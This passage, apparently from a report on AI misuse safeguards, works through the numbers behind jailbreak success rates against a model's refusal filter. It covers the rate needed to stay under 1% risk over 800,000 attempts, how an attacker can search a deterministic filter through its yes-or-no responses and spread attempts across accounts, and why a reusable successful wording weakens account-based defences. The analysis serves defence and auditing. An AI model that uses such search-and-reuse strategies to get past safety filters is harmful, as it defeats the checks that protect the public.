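To keep the chance of any success below 1% over 800,000 attempts, the chance p that a single attempt succeeds has to be below about 1 in 80 million. Nobody could confirm this by testing, because 95% confidence would require about 240 million attempts without a success. The operator therefore must not deliberately let some requests through at random. A filter without randomness stops an attacker from getting through by repeating the same request, but a patient attacker can still use its yes-or-no responses to search for a request that passes. The operator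 therefore also needs bans, monitoring across accounts and limits on who gets access. OpenAI planned to open Astra's most advanced cyber capabilities first to a group of testers, which reduces the number of accounts an attacker could use.

People disagree about how much one success matters. For novices trying to produce a known pathogen, OpenAI is less concerned about a single answer that gets past one layer, because it expects such an attacker to need repeated help tailored to each step. If p is 1% and every refusal counts as a flag, an attacker needs on average 100 attempts and 5 accounts to get one useful answer, but 3,000 attempts and about 150 accounts to get 30, which gives the operator many more chances to notice.

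The argument fails if the first successful wording also works for every later question. The attacker then has to search only once, and may get the remaining 29 answers without raising a flag. OpenAI prioritises such reusable attacks in its cyber threat model. An auditor should test whether a successful wording also works on other harmful requests before counting the larger number of accounts in the operator's favour.
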